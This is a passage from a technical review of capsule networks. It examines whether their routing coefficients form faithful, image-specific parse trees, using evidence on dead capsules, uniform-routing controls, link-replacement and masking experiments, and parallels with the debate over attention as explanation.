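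A parse tree can be correct even if its links vary little between images. Of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, for example, only deer have antlers. An antler capsule should give all its weight to "deer" whenever it is active, so a correct one would have a ratio of 0. The graph could still change between images, because the antler node would appear only in some of them. A high ratio can also mislead, since a capsule whose parent was picked at random would score 1.

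This defence works only if the antler capsule is inactive when there are no antlers. Mitterreiter and colleagues also measured activity, and found that every primary capsule was active on every image. In the CIFAR-10 network with the ratio of 0.06, the 128 primary capsules had an average length of 0.90. Squashing keeps every length below 1, so the average capsule can't have been inactive on more than a tenth of the images. These capsules link directly to the classes, and the links don't form a parse tree in either of the two possible cases. If a capsule had a fixed link to "deer", it would also send its weight there for ships and trucks. If the capsules instead spread their weight over the classes in nearly the same way for every image, most of them would have no particular parent.

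The argument is weaker for digits. A primary capsule that covers the whole image might represent something that every digit has, such as its longest stroke, in which case it should stay active. But its parent would have to change with the digit. The best affNIST network with one routing layer had a ratio of 0.31, which is about what a capsule would get by alternating between two digits. A capsule for a stroke found in all ten digits should move among all ten. Mitterreiter and colleagues also found that capsule activity changed when they rotated or shifted a digit, even though its parts were still there.

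### Weak links in the original network

The 2017 network has a different problem: its links are nearly uniform and barely change with the image. In *Training Deep Capsule Networks*, Peer, Stabinger and Rodriguez-Sanchez (2018) tested the model that Sabour and colleagues had trained on MNIST. They averaged each primary capsule's largest coefficient in each image and got 0.11, whereas a parse tree would give close to 1 and uniform routing 0.10. The standard deviation of each capsule's most variable link averaged 0.008, less than 3% of the 0.3 expected from perfect routing. The antler defence can't explain these results, because a capsule with one correct parent would have a strong link to it.

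However, both figures are averages over all 1,152 primary capsules, and a nearly inactive capsule keeps a coefficient of about 0.1 for every class. If 14 capsules had a coefficient of 0.9 on one digit and the other 1,138 stayed at 0.1, the average would still be 0.11. The average could therefore miss a small parse tree among the active capsules. Weighting it by each capsule's activity would have been more informative.

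Peer and colleagues attribute the problem to how dynamic routing measures agreement. It uses a scalar product, which can be large because the vote is long, even if the vote points in a rather different direction from the higher capsule's output. They propose dynamic deep routing, which makes three changes to fix this.

1. Agreement depends on the distance between a vote and the higher capsule's output, so a long vote gains nothing from its length alone.
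2. A higher capsule's output is computed only from votes whose coefficients are at least 1/n, which excludes parts that fit other wholes better.
3. A scale factor makes the links sharper. Peer and colleagues chose it so that a capsule gives 0.9 of its weight to a parent whose output is half as far from its vote as the others are.

With the same architecture, the average largest coefficient rose to 0.73 and the variation to 0.23. The rise in the coefficient is not very surprising, because the scale factor was designed to produce strong links. The rise in variation is better evidence, because nothing in the procedure fixes how often a capsule changes parents, but neither number shows that the chosen parent is the right one.

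The number of routing iterations also affects both measures. In a network with two additional capsule layers, dynamic routing with three iterations gave an average largest coefficient of 0.19 and a variation of 0.10. With eleven iterations, these rose to 0.53 and 0.26. Running more iterations can therefore make a graph look more responsive to the image as well as more like a tree. Mitterreiter and colleagues used ten iterations on affNIST, so too few iterations don't explain their low scores in the middle layers.

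In a later version of their paper, Peer and colleagues added a control that compares how much the links vary across images of all classes with how much they vary across images of a single class. If the links depend on which object is present, they should vary less within one class. Under both dynamic routing and EM routing, the variation was the same in both cases. Under a revised version of their own distance-based procedure, it was lower within one class. This comparison is stronger evidence than the overall amount of variation, because random changes of parent would not make the links vary less within one class.

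Some changes to the input can't affect the links. In *Limitation of Capsule Networks*, Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez (2019) proved that dynamic routing and EM routing cannot learn certain simple problems, because they cannot distinguish an input from its negative. In dynamic routing, if every lower capsule's output changes sign, so does every vote and every higher capsule's output. The two minus signs cancel in the agreement, so the coefficients stay the same. The class capsules also keep their lengths, so the network gives the same answer. The result applies to the numbers that enter the routing layer, not to an image with its black and white pixels swapped, because the earlier convolutions can treat the original and swapped images quite differently.

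### Dead capsules

Mitterreiter and colleagues found that the number of active capsules falls sharply in the upper layers of the affNIST networks they studied. They call a capsule dead if both the mean and the standard deviation of its length stay below small thresholds.

| Capsule layer | Average length | Capsules active per image | Dead capsules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (primary) | 0.95 | 16.0 of 16 | none |
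| 2 | 0.32 | 11.2 of 16 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 5.6 of 16 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.12 | 3.5 of 16 | 63% |
| 5 (class) | 0.15 | 3.1 of 10 | none |

On CIFAR-10, up to 84% of the capsules in a layer were dead, meaning they were inactive for every image. Some decline in active capsules from lower to higher layers is expected, since an image contains fewer wholes than parts. That doesn't explain dead capsules, because a whole that is absent from one image should be present in another.

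A layer with fewer active capsules than classes can in principle still distinguish the classes, although Mitterreiter and colleagues argue that it can't carry separate information about each one. A calculator display forms all ten digits from seven bars, and six or seven living capsules could likewise distinguish ten digits by switching on and off. This explanation is harder to apply to their affNIST network with five routing layers, where 29 of the 32 capsules in the fourth layer were dead. The other three have only eight combinations of on and off, too few for ten digits, yet the network still classified 84% of the images correctly. A drawing of which nodes are active would therefore leave out much of the information about the digit, which must have been in the numbers inside those three capsules or in finer differences in their lengths and links.

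### Why a dead capsule stays dead

Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient of the loss. For a vote û = Wu, the gradient for W is the gradient at the vote multiplied by u, and the gradient for u is the gradient at the vote multiplied by W. The size of each therefore affects the gradient for the other.

For example, if W and u are single numbers and the gradient at the vote is 1, each receives a gradient equal to the other's value. When both are 0.5, each receives 0.5. When both have fallen to 0.01, each receives 0.01, and at zero neither can change. A silent capsule therefore gives its outgoing weights little or no gradient, and small outgoing weights pass almost no gradient back to the layers below that could revive the capsule. Mitterreiter and colleagues tracked capsule lengths throughout training and observed that dead capsules never became active again.

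Class capsules stay active because the margin loss acts on each of them directly. If the image shows a 9 and the capsule for 9 has length ℓ, the gradient for that capsule's output has size 2(0.9 − ℓ). This is 0.8 when the length is 0.5 and 1.78 when the length is 0.01, so a shorter capsule gets a stronger push to grow. Every class is the correct answer for some training images, so all ten capsules get this push. An intermediate capsule has no label of its own and depends on whatever gradient reaches it through the vote matrices.

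The original squashing function is almost flat near zero, so it would undo much of this protection. But intermediate capsules died even with the more sensitive function that Mitterreiter and colleagues used, so the flatness can't be the only cause.

The gradient argument explains why silent capsules do not recover, but not why they become silent. Routing may start the process, because each lower capsule divides its weight among the higher capsules, and those that receive too little can shrink to zero, as in the simulations by Ye and colleagues. A capsule that receives little weight on most images early in training could end up with too little activity to learn from. Primary capsules do not depend on weight routed from a layer below, which would explain why none of them died.

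### Other routing methods

Dead capsules also occur with routing methods other than dynamic routing. In *Vanishing Activations*, Everett, Zhong and Leontidis (2023) tested EM routing, Variational Bayes routing and self-routing. Variational Bayes routing is a relative of EM routing that also models uncertainty about the clusters. In self-routing, each capsule uses learned weights to compute its coefficients from its own output, without measuring agreement. They placed between one and ten capsule layers between the primary and class capsules and trained on five image sets, from MNIST to photographs of ten dog breeds. Dead capsules were more common in deeper networks, and networks with more of them were less accurate. Self-routing was the least affected, but it did not improve with depth either.

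Everett and colleagues also tracked capsule activations while training a ten-layer network with EM routing on the dog photographs. The activations varied widely after the first epoch, but by epoch 50 all the capsules were dead and accuracy was 11.9%, barely better than guessing. In a three-layer network on MNIST, the capsules stayed active and accuracy reached 98.7%. The researchers suggest that all these routing methods limit how much information passes through many layers, because they multiply poses by activations that are often small.

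The count of dead capsules probably includes some that work well. A capsule counts as dead if its activation, averaged over all images and positions, is at most 0.01. Suppose a capsule type detects noses, and in every image its activation is 0.6 at one position in an 8 by 8 grid and 0 at the other 63. Its average is just over 0.009, so it counts as dead even though it detects the nose every time. This objection doesn't apply to the collapse of the ten-layer network, because its accuracy collapsed too, but it makes smaller differences in the number of dead capsules harder to interpret.

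Sahu and Altahhan (2024), in *Mitigating Vanishing Activations in Deep CapsNets Using Channel Pruning*, reproduced the problem on CIFAR-10 by adding capsule layers one at a time until accuracy fell to about 10%. To try to fix it, they removed the convolutional channels that carried the least independent information, rebuilt the capsule layers on the remaining channels and retrained the network. This reduced the number of inactive capsules and improved accuracy. However, their method can count an active capsule as inactive, because it averages the capsule's output vectors over all images before measuring the length. If the output points in one direction for half the images and in the opposite direction for the other half, the average is zero even though the capsule is active for every image.

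### Later work on links and parts

Venkataraman, Anand and Sarma (2020), in *Learning Compositional Structures for Deep Learning*, argued that the success of routing depends on the entropy of its coefficients, which is 0 when a capsule gives all its weight to one parent and about 2.3 when it divides the weight evenly among ten. They added entropy to the training loss and found that networks with lower entropy were better at detecting changes in how an object was composed. Networks without routing did about as badly as convolutional networks. This suggests that training can correct the weak links of the 2017 network. But low entropy doesn't guarantee that the links change with the image, because a capsule that gives all its weight to "deer" for every photograph also has an entropy of 0.

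In *EADR* (2025), Babaei, Pham and colleagues built entropy into the routing procedure and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.2% to 85.7%. They also present the change as an improvement in interpretability. But their entropy term enters only in the last iteration, after the network has computed that iteration's coefficients, and it alters the higher capsules' outputs. For the same votes, the routing graph would be identical to the one from ordinary dynamic routing. The graph could improve only if training led the network to produce different votes, and they did not measure whether the links became sharper or more variable.

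Other recent designs try to make deeper or larger capsule networks work. Liu, Cheng and colleagues, in *Capsule Networks With Residual Pose Routing*, pass each pose up to the next layer through an identity mapping, which keeps the gradient from vanishing. This directly addresses the cause of permanent capsule death, but the copied part of the signal follows the same route for every image. Hu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MSPCaps*, select the pairs of predictions that agree best across several image scales, and report better accuracy than their baselines with networks of 344,000 to 10.9 million parameters. Both designs are advances in classification, but they don't show whether the parse tree changes with the image, because a network with fixed links can also classify well.

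Researchers who apply capsule networks sometimes regard steady links as a strength. *CapsFake* (2025) describes a network that detects edited images from visual, textual and frequency information, and includes a histogram of the network's coupling coefficients over all the test images from one dataset. The coefficients for the visual capsules lie between 0.0018 and 0.0030, which the paper interprets as a strong and consistent contribution. Values within a range of 0.0012 can't have a standard deviation above 0.0006, so these links hardly change with the image. They may still contribute to a good detector, but a graph drawn from them would look almost the same for a genuine photograph and an edited one.

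The most informative reply to the negative results concerns how well the network finds parts. In *SynDaCaTE*, Levi and van der Wilk (2025) generated images of lines, characters and words, so they knew every part and its pose. Trained directly on the images, the 2017 capsule network needed far more examples than a modern convolutional network to reach the same accuracy. When both networks were instead given features from another network that had learned to locate the parts, both improved greatly and performed almost equally well. Levi and van der Wilk conclude that the capsule network's bottleneck is finding parts in an image, and that it is no better than a convolutional network at combining them into wholes. This fits the finding that all primary capsules are active on every image, and Mitterreiter and colleagues had already suspected that the convolutions below those capsules were at fault.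 However, Levi and van der Wilk compared accuracy, so they did not establish whether the links became correct once the network had good parts.

*Modern GLOM* (2026) goes further and argues that routing should be removed. Linking N parts to M wholes requires N × M decisions, which the paper considers too much to expect from gradient descent. Instead, each part would predict a vector for the whole, and parts whose vectors form a cluster would belong together. Coupling coefficients would then no longer be needed to identify the grouping.

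Links can be tested directly, however they are produced, by comparing them with known parts and parents. *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) does this for two networks built from slots, which are vectors that compete to represent regions of an image. The first network finds objects and then divides them into parts, and the second finds parts and groups them into objects. On photographs with annotated parts, the first located only 2.2% of the parts and the second 1.7%. The researchers could check a part's parent only where the network had found both the part and its object, which was less than 1% of all parts. In those cases, the link was correct 96% of the time in the first network and 98% in the second. The first network's score partly reflects its design, because it looks for parts only inside an object it has already found,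 whereas the second has to learn its links.

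## Whether the output depends on the links

A link to the correct parent explains a prediction only if the prediction depends on that link. Researchers can check this by calculating how much each link adds to the output, or by changing the links and seeing whether the prediction changes.

### What each link contributes

In dynamic routing, a class capsule adds up its weighted votes, sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ ûᵢⱼ, and squashes the result. Squashing never makes a shorter vector overtake a longer one, so the network predicts the class with the longest weighted sum. If dⱼ is a vector of length 1 that points the same way as sⱼ, then

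‖sⱼ‖ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ (ûᵢⱼ · dⱼ)

The scalar product ûᵢⱼ · dⱼ measures how far part i's vote extends in the direction of the capsule's output. Multiplying it by the coefficient gives the part's contribution, and all the parts' contributions add up exactly to the length before squashing.

Suppose one part has a link of 0.9 to the capsule for 9. Its vote points the same way as the capsule's output but has a length of only 0.1, so it contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Another part has a link of 0.5 and a vote of length 1 in the same direction, so it contributes 0.5. A graph drawn from the coefficients would show the first part as more important, although the second contributes more than five times as much.

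A part's contribution depends on the direction of its vote as well as the vote's length. A part with a link of 0.3 and a vote of length 1 at right angles to the output contributes nothing. If the vote points directly away from the output, the contribution is −0.3, and the part counts against the class that the graph links it to.

The formula can also explain why the network chose a 9 over a 4, by subtracting each part's contribution to the 4 from its contribution to the 9. A part that contributes 0.3 to the 9 and nothing to the 4 adds 0.3 to the difference, while a part that contributes 0.5 to both adds nothing, even though it contributes more to the 9.

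### What the contributions leave out

The contributions correctly describe the final weighted sum, but they don't predict exactly what would happen if a part were missing. Routing computes the coefficients from all the votes together, so removing one part can change the other parts' links.

The earlier example with wholes A and B shows the size of this effect. Three parts cast identical votes for A, and after three iterations they contribute 0.82, 0.82 and 0.76 to it, a total of 2.39. If the third part is removed and routing runs again, the total falls to 1.50, because A attracts less agreement from the start and the other two links reach only 0.75 each. If those two links had stayed the same, the total would have been 1.63. Removing the third part therefore lowers A's total by 0.89, more than the 0.76 that the part contributed.

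In networks with several capsule layers, the direction of an intermediate capsule's output matters as well as its length, because the next layer multiplies the whole vector by new matrices. A vote at right angles to that output adds nothing to its length, but removing the vote would turn the output, because the sideways components of all the votes currently cancel. This could change every vote that the capsule casts. A part could therefore matter a great deal even though it adds nothing to the length of the capsule it votes for.

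The formula is also limited to dynamic routing and similar procedures. EM routing averages the votes and measures how closely they cluster, so its output is not a simple sum that can be divided among the parts. For these reasons, researchers need experiments as well as the formula.

### Training without routing

The usual control is uniform routing, which gives every link the same fixed weight. Each class capsule then adds up its votes, so the layer works like an ordinary fully connected layer followed by squashing. Researchers can train a network this way from the start, or train it with routing and equalise the links afterwards.

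If a network trained without routing does equally well, the task doesn't require routing. A network trained with routing might still rely on it, though. To find out, researchers have to replace the routing coefficients in the trained network and check whether its output changes.

Paik and colleagues ran both experiments. In the first, they placed a capsule layer on top of a 34-layer convolutional network and trained it on CIFAR-10 three times with each setting. Besides dynamic routing and EM routing, they tested three newer procedures: a variant of dynamic routing derived from an optimisation problem, a group-equivariant procedure that measures agreement by distance, and an attention-based one. The table gives their average test accuracies in percent.

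| Procedure | Uniform links | Routing, 2 iterations | Routing, 3 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic routing | 90.9 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| EM routing | 93.0 | 92.8 | 92.6 |
| Optimisation-based | 93.4 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| Group-equivariant | 91.4 | 91.2 | 91.5 |
| Attention-based | 93.2 | 83.2 | 70.3 |

Only the group-equivariant procedure beat its uniform control, and its margin of 0.15 percentage points was smaller than the variation between its runs, which exceeded a point. Dynamic routing scored about two points below its uniform control, a gap well beyond the variation between runs. Paik and colleagues also tried random links, drawn afresh at each iteration from between 0.8 and 1.2. These did about as well as uniform links, which is unsurprising because no random link could be more than 1.5 times as strong as another.

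Other checks gave similar results. As the researchers lowered a parameter that sharpens the links in the optimisation-based procedure, its accuracy rose towards that of uniform routing. Adding more capsule layers or using a feature extractor of only two layers didn't make routing useful. They also regrouped the neurons into arbitrary but fixed capsules and saw no harm to learning. If the neurons in a capsule jointly described one part, regrouping them should have harmed learning, unless training adapted to the new groups.

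Mitterreiter and colleagues also trained uniform versions of their networks. On affNIST, the uniform version was more accurate for all 21 architectures they list, by three to eight percentage points. The best networks with routing reached 88%, while their uniform versions reached 92%. Training stopped once a network reached a fixed accuracy on ordinary digits, so this gap concerns distorted digits and is mainly evidence about robustness.

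In their CIFAR-10 results, by contrast, routing did at least as well as uniform links in all 21 architectures listed, and better in 19. Three of the uniform networks scored only 13% to 21%, which suggests that their training had failed. In the other 18 architectures, routing was more accurate by about 2.5 percentage points on average. The paper's main text nevertheless states that uniform links were more accurate on both datasets. Swapped column headings could explain the contradiction, but the accuracies in the routing column match those that Mitterreiter and colleagues report elsewhere for the networks whose routing they analysed, so the statement in the main text is probably wrong.

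The listed architectures also seem to be the ones that did best with routing, which biases the comparison slightly in routing's favour. Even so, routing may have helped on CIFAR-10, though a parse tree for each image is less likely to be the reason. The best network with one routing layer scored 78% with routing and 76% without. Its links hardly varied between images, so they acted like fixed weights, which the vote matrices could have learned anyway. The two extra points may therefore come from routing's effect on training.

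The 2018 work on EM routing gives stronger evidence that routing matters. The first iteration alone amounts to uniform routing, and Hinton and colleagues cut the error rate on smallNORB to 2.2% by adding a second. Paik and colleagues found no such benefit from EM routing on the same images, but their network misclassified about 9% of them, so it may not have reproduced what made the original work. It also had a much larger convolutional network below the capsules, which may have left little for routing to improve. Some capsule networks clearly don't need routing, but the smallNORB result makes it risky to say the same of all of them.

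### Replacing the links in a trained network

The second experiment by Paik and colleagues comes closest to a direct test of faithfulness. They trained networks on smallNORB with routing, then kept the learned weights and replaced the routing coefficients during testing. Networks trained with three routing iterations got uniform coefficients, and those trained with ten got random coefficients between 0.8 and 1.2. The table gives accuracies in percent.

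| Procedure | Trained and tested with 3 iterations | Same training, uniform links in testing | Trained and tested with 10 iterations | Same training, random links in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic routing | 91.1 | 91.4 | 91.7 | 91.2 |
| EM routing | 91.2 | 91.6 | 90.5 | 91.2 |
| Optimisation-based | 90.9 | 90.9 | 89.3 | 91.0 |
| Group-equivariant | 90.1 | 90.0 | 89.2 | 89.7 |
| Attention-based | 84.0 | 84.1 | 58.4 | 58.2 |

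No replacement reduced accuracy by more than about half a percentage point, and most raised it slightly. The result for dynamic routing with ten iterations is especially strong evidence against the routing graph as a faithful explanation. Ten iterations polarise the links, so the graph looks like a clean parse tree. But when Paik and colleagues replaced those links with nearly equal ones, accuracy fell by only 0.5 percentage points, less than the variation between runs.

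With ten iterations, the attention-based procedure did very badly, and equalising the links afterwards made almost no difference. The poor accuracy must therefore have come from what the network learned during training, not from its final links.

Paik and colleagues suggest that the networks learn to give consistent answers however strong the links are, much as networks trained with random noise learn to tolerate it. The votes may also separate the classes so well that nearly any positive weighting gives the same winner. Either way, differences in link strength do not seem to explain these networks' accuracy.

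Individual predictions could have changed even though accuracy barely did. Two networks with accuracies of 91.1% and 91.4% could disagree on up to 17.5% of images, if they never made a mistake on the same one. That much disagreement is unlikely, because the two networks share all their weights. But routing could matter for a minority of difficult images, and the graph might still be a useful explanation for those. Counting the changed predictions would have shown whether routing matters for some images.

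### The dispute over attention weights

NLP researchers had a similar argument about attention. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the attention weights in text models show which words a prediction depends on. They reasoned that if they do, the weights should correlate with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

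Most of their models used an encoder that reads a text in both directions before attention assigns weights to the words. They compared attention with gradients using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. With this encoder, the averages for each dataset and class ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

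This difference probably matters for capsules too. An encoder that reads the whole text mixes information about neighbouring words into each word's vector, so a high weight on one word may reflect information from another. Neighbouring primary capsules in the 2017 network also share information, because their windows on the image overlap heavily. If several capsules receive information about the same loop, routing could shift weight between them without changing the answer.

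Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. In one example, a model gave a negative film review a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive, and put a lot of attention on the word "waste". They found a very different set of weights, emphasising "was", that gave the same score. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006. They concluded that highlighting the attended words is misleading, because the two highlights cannot both be the reason for the prediction.

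Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, manipulated the attention weights of trained text classifiers and reached a milder conclusion. Larger weights tended to have larger effects, but gradients often predicted those effects better than the weights did. The paper describes attention as a noisy indicator of importance. The contribution formula gives one reason to expect the same of capsules. The gradient of a class capsule's length with respect to a coefficient is ûᵢⱼ · dⱼ, which the coefficient alone does not include.

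Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace changed the weights. A model learns to compute its attention weights together with everything else, so replacing them by hand creates a combination the model would never produce. They also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only possible one. When a model combines 179 words into a single score, many different weightings will give the same score, so a separate search for each text will almost certainly find one.

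They proposed better tests, the simplest of which was to train the models with equal attention weights. This lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) by less than 0.01 on two news datasets. When the task was to recognise diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped the news datasets from the rest of their study because, they argued, attention can't explain a model's output on a task that doesn't require it.

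In another test, the researchers took the attention weights from a trained model and imposed them on a simpler network that sees each word without its context. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help. On the diabetes task, the simpler network scored 0.404 with equal weights and 0.753 with the trained weights. The researchers also trained complete models to predict as the original did, but with attention weights as different as possible from the original ones. With these adversarial weights, the simpler network scored only 0.503. The adversarial weights also did much worse than the trained weights on film reviews, but equally well on a task about types of anaemia. Attention weights can evidently carry information about the words, even when other weights would give the same prediction.

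The capsule results hold up fairly well against these objections. Replacing the coefficients creates an unfamiliar combination of coefficients and votes, perhaps more so than in attention, since routing computes the coefficients directly from the votes. But accuracy stayed the same, and the unfamiliarity would mainly be a problem if accuracy had collapsed, because it could then have caused the collapse. Paik and colleagues also used the same simple replacement for every image, which is much less likely to succeed by luck than a special set of links searched for each image.

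On CIFAR-10, the dynamic-routing network that Paik and colleagues tested fails the equal-weights test proposed by Wiegreffe and Pinter. Mitterreiter and colleagues' networks pass it by a small margin, so their coefficients are worth testing further. Researchers could impose the coefficients on a simpler classifier that processes each patch of the image separately. Comparing several trained copies of a network would be harder, because capsule 407 in one copy need not correspond to capsule 407 in another. Researchers would have to compare maps of the image instead of individual links.

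Later work on attention still distinguishes looking at weights from testing their effects. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) treats an attention layer as unlikely to explain anything if something else can replace it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers removed attention heads, the units that compute separate sets of attention weights. Some heads with high weights were among the least important, and some with lower weights were essential for unusual inputs.

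*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) redistributes the attention in language models and verifies that 16% to 24% of it has moved before testing whether the models' behaviour changes as predicted. Capsule experiments need the same check because the links of the 2017 network are already nearly uniform, so equalising them would hardly change most of them. An unchanged prediction would then show that the graph contained little information to begin with, but not how the network would respond to a substantial change to the links.

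### Masking capsules by their average links

Researchers can also leave the links unchanged and use them to choose which capsules to keep. If the coefficients identify the important capsules, the network should work almost as well with the other capsules set to zero.

Bondarenko and colleagues tried this with their EM-routing network for MNIST, using the following procedure.

1. Run the training images through the network and save the coefficients from the last routing iteration.
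2. Average each link's coefficient over all the images.
3. For each lower capsule, calculate the variance of these averages across the higher capsules that it links to.
4. Rank the capsules by this variance and mask those at the bottom.

Under this ranking, a capsule that averages 0.8 for one parent and 0.2 for another counts as more important than one that averages 0.5 for both. The reasoning is that a capsule with a clearly higher average for one parent should influence the result more.

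Bondarenko and colleagues masked 14% of the input capsules in the first convolutional capsule layer, 42% in the second and 58% in the class layer. Masking the inputs of any one layer reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point. Masking both upper layers reduced it from 97% to 92%, and masking all three reduced it to 91%. They consider this a good first step towards explaining predictions with routing coefficients.

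However, the ranking has little to do with the graph for a particular image. A capsule with perfect routing, as Mitterreiter and colleagues define it, chooses every parent equally often. Its average coefficients would have zero variance, so Bondarenko and colleagues would mask it first. Capsules whose links stay the same across images rank higher, so the experiment tests fixed connections more than a parse tree built for each image.

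It also lacks a comparison with random masks. Neural networks often have spare capacity, and this one might have kept 91% accuracy after losing any 14%, 42% and 58% of those capsules. If random masks of the same sizes cut accuracy to 40%, the coefficients would clearly contain information about which capsules matter. Without that comparison, the result mostly shows that the network doesn't need many of its capsules.

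The drop from 97% to 91% is also more serious than it looks, because the share of misclassified digits tripled, from 3% to 9%. The combined masks also show that the capsules' effects are not independent. The masks on the two upper layers each lower accuracy by at most one point alone, but together they lower it by five. A score that ranks capsules one at a time would not reflect this, as Jacovi and Goldberg's caution about erasure suggests.

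### Forward and backward paths

Tawalbeh and Oramas came closer to testing the graph for one image by tracing paths through the network. They ranked the filters in the ordinary convolutional layer by average output and kept the 35 highest for MNIST and SVHN. They then used the coupling coefficients in two ways to choose ten primary capsules.

- The forward path ignores the predicted class. It considers the coefficients towards all the classes, discards those of 0.4 or less, and keeps the capsules with the highest remaining values.
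- The backward path starts from the prediction. If the network predicts a 9, it ranks the primary capsules by their coefficients towards the capsule for 9 and keeps the highest.

Tawalbeh and Oramas set everything outside the path to zero and had the network classify the image again. They kept the smallest number of filters and capsules that gave the highest accuracy on validation images. The table shows the accuracies on test images in percent.

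| Images | Dynamic, full network | Dynamic, forward | Dynamic, backward | EM, full network | EM, forward | EM, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1 | 95.1 | 78.5 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 97.6 |
| SVHN | 91.0 | 88.3 | 87.2 | 80.0 | 78.9 | 78.7 |
| CelebA | 92.0 | 86.2 | 80.6 | 85.7 | 85.2 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 72.2 | 65.0 | 71.2 |

Ten of the 1,152 primary capsules can still classify 95% of MNIST digits. The network's reconstructions from them also fit the idea that they respond to the object. The MNIST digits were incomplete but recognisable, and the SVHN house numbers often lost the pieces of neighbouring digits. Tawalbeh and Oramas conclude that a few units are enough to define a path through the network.

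With dynamic routing on MNIST, the backward path was much worse than the forward path, and it raised the error rate from 0.9% to 21.5%. It should have been the better explanation, because it selects capsules by their links to the class that the network predicted. One possible reason, based on the contribution formula, is that the capsules with the highest coefficients towards the 9 may have short votes, or votes that barely align with the output, so keeping them would not preserve the prediction. Ranking capsules by contribution instead of by coefficient might do much better, and it would have been easy to compare the two rankings.

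With EM routing, both paths had almost no effect on MNIST and caused only small losses on SVHN and CelebA. This could mean that EM routing's coefficients are a better guide to importance, or that the network is so redundant that many different sets of capsules would work. Tawalbeh and Oramas noticed that the selected capsules in this network did not seem class-specific, which makes the second explanation more plausible. They report no results for random masks, which could distinguish between the two.

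Keeping only a few capsules can show that they are sufficient for a prediction, but testing whether they are necessary requires removing them and keeping the rest. If a hundred different groups of ten capsules carry the same information, each group can support the prediction alone, but removing one group may change nothing. A graph that highlights a single group would then misrepresent what the full network depends on.

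The coefficients determine which capsules a path keeps, but the average outputs determine which convolutional filters it keeps. Accuracy on SVHN fell even when Tawalbeh and Oramas masked only the filters, so some of the losses in the table may have nothing to do with the links.

### The rise on CIFAR-10

The strangest numbers in the table are for CIFAR-10 with dynamic routing, where masking most of the network raised accuracy from 84.3% to more than 99%. Tawalbeh and Oramas mention the increase but don't explain it. Masking can sometimes help a network by removing noise, but here it would have had to eliminate nearly all the errors. The accuracy would also be far higher than Sabour and colleagues got by combining seven networks.

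The validation results add to the suspicion. The full network correctly classified 93.6% of the validation images and 84.3% of the test images, a gap of 9.3 points. With the backward path, it scored 99.9% on both. Removing noise might improve both scores, but it would be odd if it also eliminated the gap.

One possible cause is that the correct answer leaked into the choice of capsules. If ten capsules were selected for each class and every photograph of a cat were then tested with the "cat" capsules, the selection would strongly bias the network toward the correct answer. This should not happen if the backward path uses only the network's own prediction. If the network predicted "dog" for a photograph of a cat, the path would keep the capsules with the strongest links to "dog", and there is no obvious reason for the answer to change to "cat" so reliably.

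Still, any explanation based on a leak must also account for why accuracy fell on the other three datasets, and why the forward path, which does not use the class, produces the same jump. Another possibility is that the researchers evaluated the masked network incorrectly. CIFAR-10 itself is not the reason, because with EM routing the forward path lowered accuracy on the same photographs by seven points. Until somebody finds the cause, the increase should not count as evidence that the paths are faithful.

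### Controls for a decisive test

A good test would start with a network whose links vary clearly between images and for which routing might matter, such as one that loses accuracy when trained without routing. Researchers could then freeze the network's weights and apply five controls.

1. Replace the coefficients with equal values, with each link's average over the training images, and with the coefficients from an image of another class. If the averages work as well as the original coefficients but equal values do not, the network depends on its general wiring and not on the graph for the image.
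2. Report how far the links moved, how many individual predictions changed, and how much the lengths of the class capsules changed. Accuracy alone can hide changes that cancel out.
3. Remove the highest-ranked parts in each image, and compare the effect with removing the lowest-ranked parts and random sets of the same size. The researchers should also keep only the highest-ranked parts, to test sufficiency as well as necessity.
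4. Run the masked network once with the remaining links fixed and once with routing recalculated. The difference shows how much of a part's effect comes from its influence on the other links.
5. Choose the number of parts on separate images, never use the correct label to select them, and repeat the test with several trained copies of the network.

Setting a capsule's output to zero can give the next layer an input unlike those it was trained on. To check for this, researchers could instead replace the output with the same capsule's output for a different image. The replacement may introduce evidence for another class, but a result that holds under both methods would be more convincing.

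The random sets should also match the selected parts in activity, because removing fifty active capsules will usually do more damage than removing fifty nearly silent ones, whatever their links are. Suppose that removing the fifty parts with the strongest links to the predicted class changed 60% of the predictions, and removing fifty random parts that were equally active changed 58%. The links would then add almost nothing to what can be learned from the activities. If the second figure were 10%, the coefficients would have identified parts that the output depends on.

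## Whether the graph survives changes of position and viewpoint

If someone rotates a handwritten 9 by ten degrees, an ideal capsule network keeps the same parts active and linked to the 9 and changes only their poses. Sabour and colleagues expected the learned vote matrices to make this possible.

Turning a solid object in depth, by contrast, hides some of its parts. A toy car's headlights can't be seen from behind, so a correct parse tree would lose the headlight nodes. Only the parts visible from both viewpoints should keep their links.

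### Accuracy, activations and links

Most tests of robustness to viewpoint measure accuracy, which is easy to measure but weak evidence about the graph. Paik and colleagues replaced the links in trained networks and accuracy hardly changed, so a network could also stay accurate on rotated images while its links changed completely. Links can change even when activations stay steady, since a capsule for a loop could stay fully active while its routing weight moved from the capsule for 9 to the capsule for 6.

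Stable links can also be misleading. If a network's links are nearly the same for every image, rotating an image will barely change them, but only because they hardly depend on the image.

### When dynamic routing keeps its links

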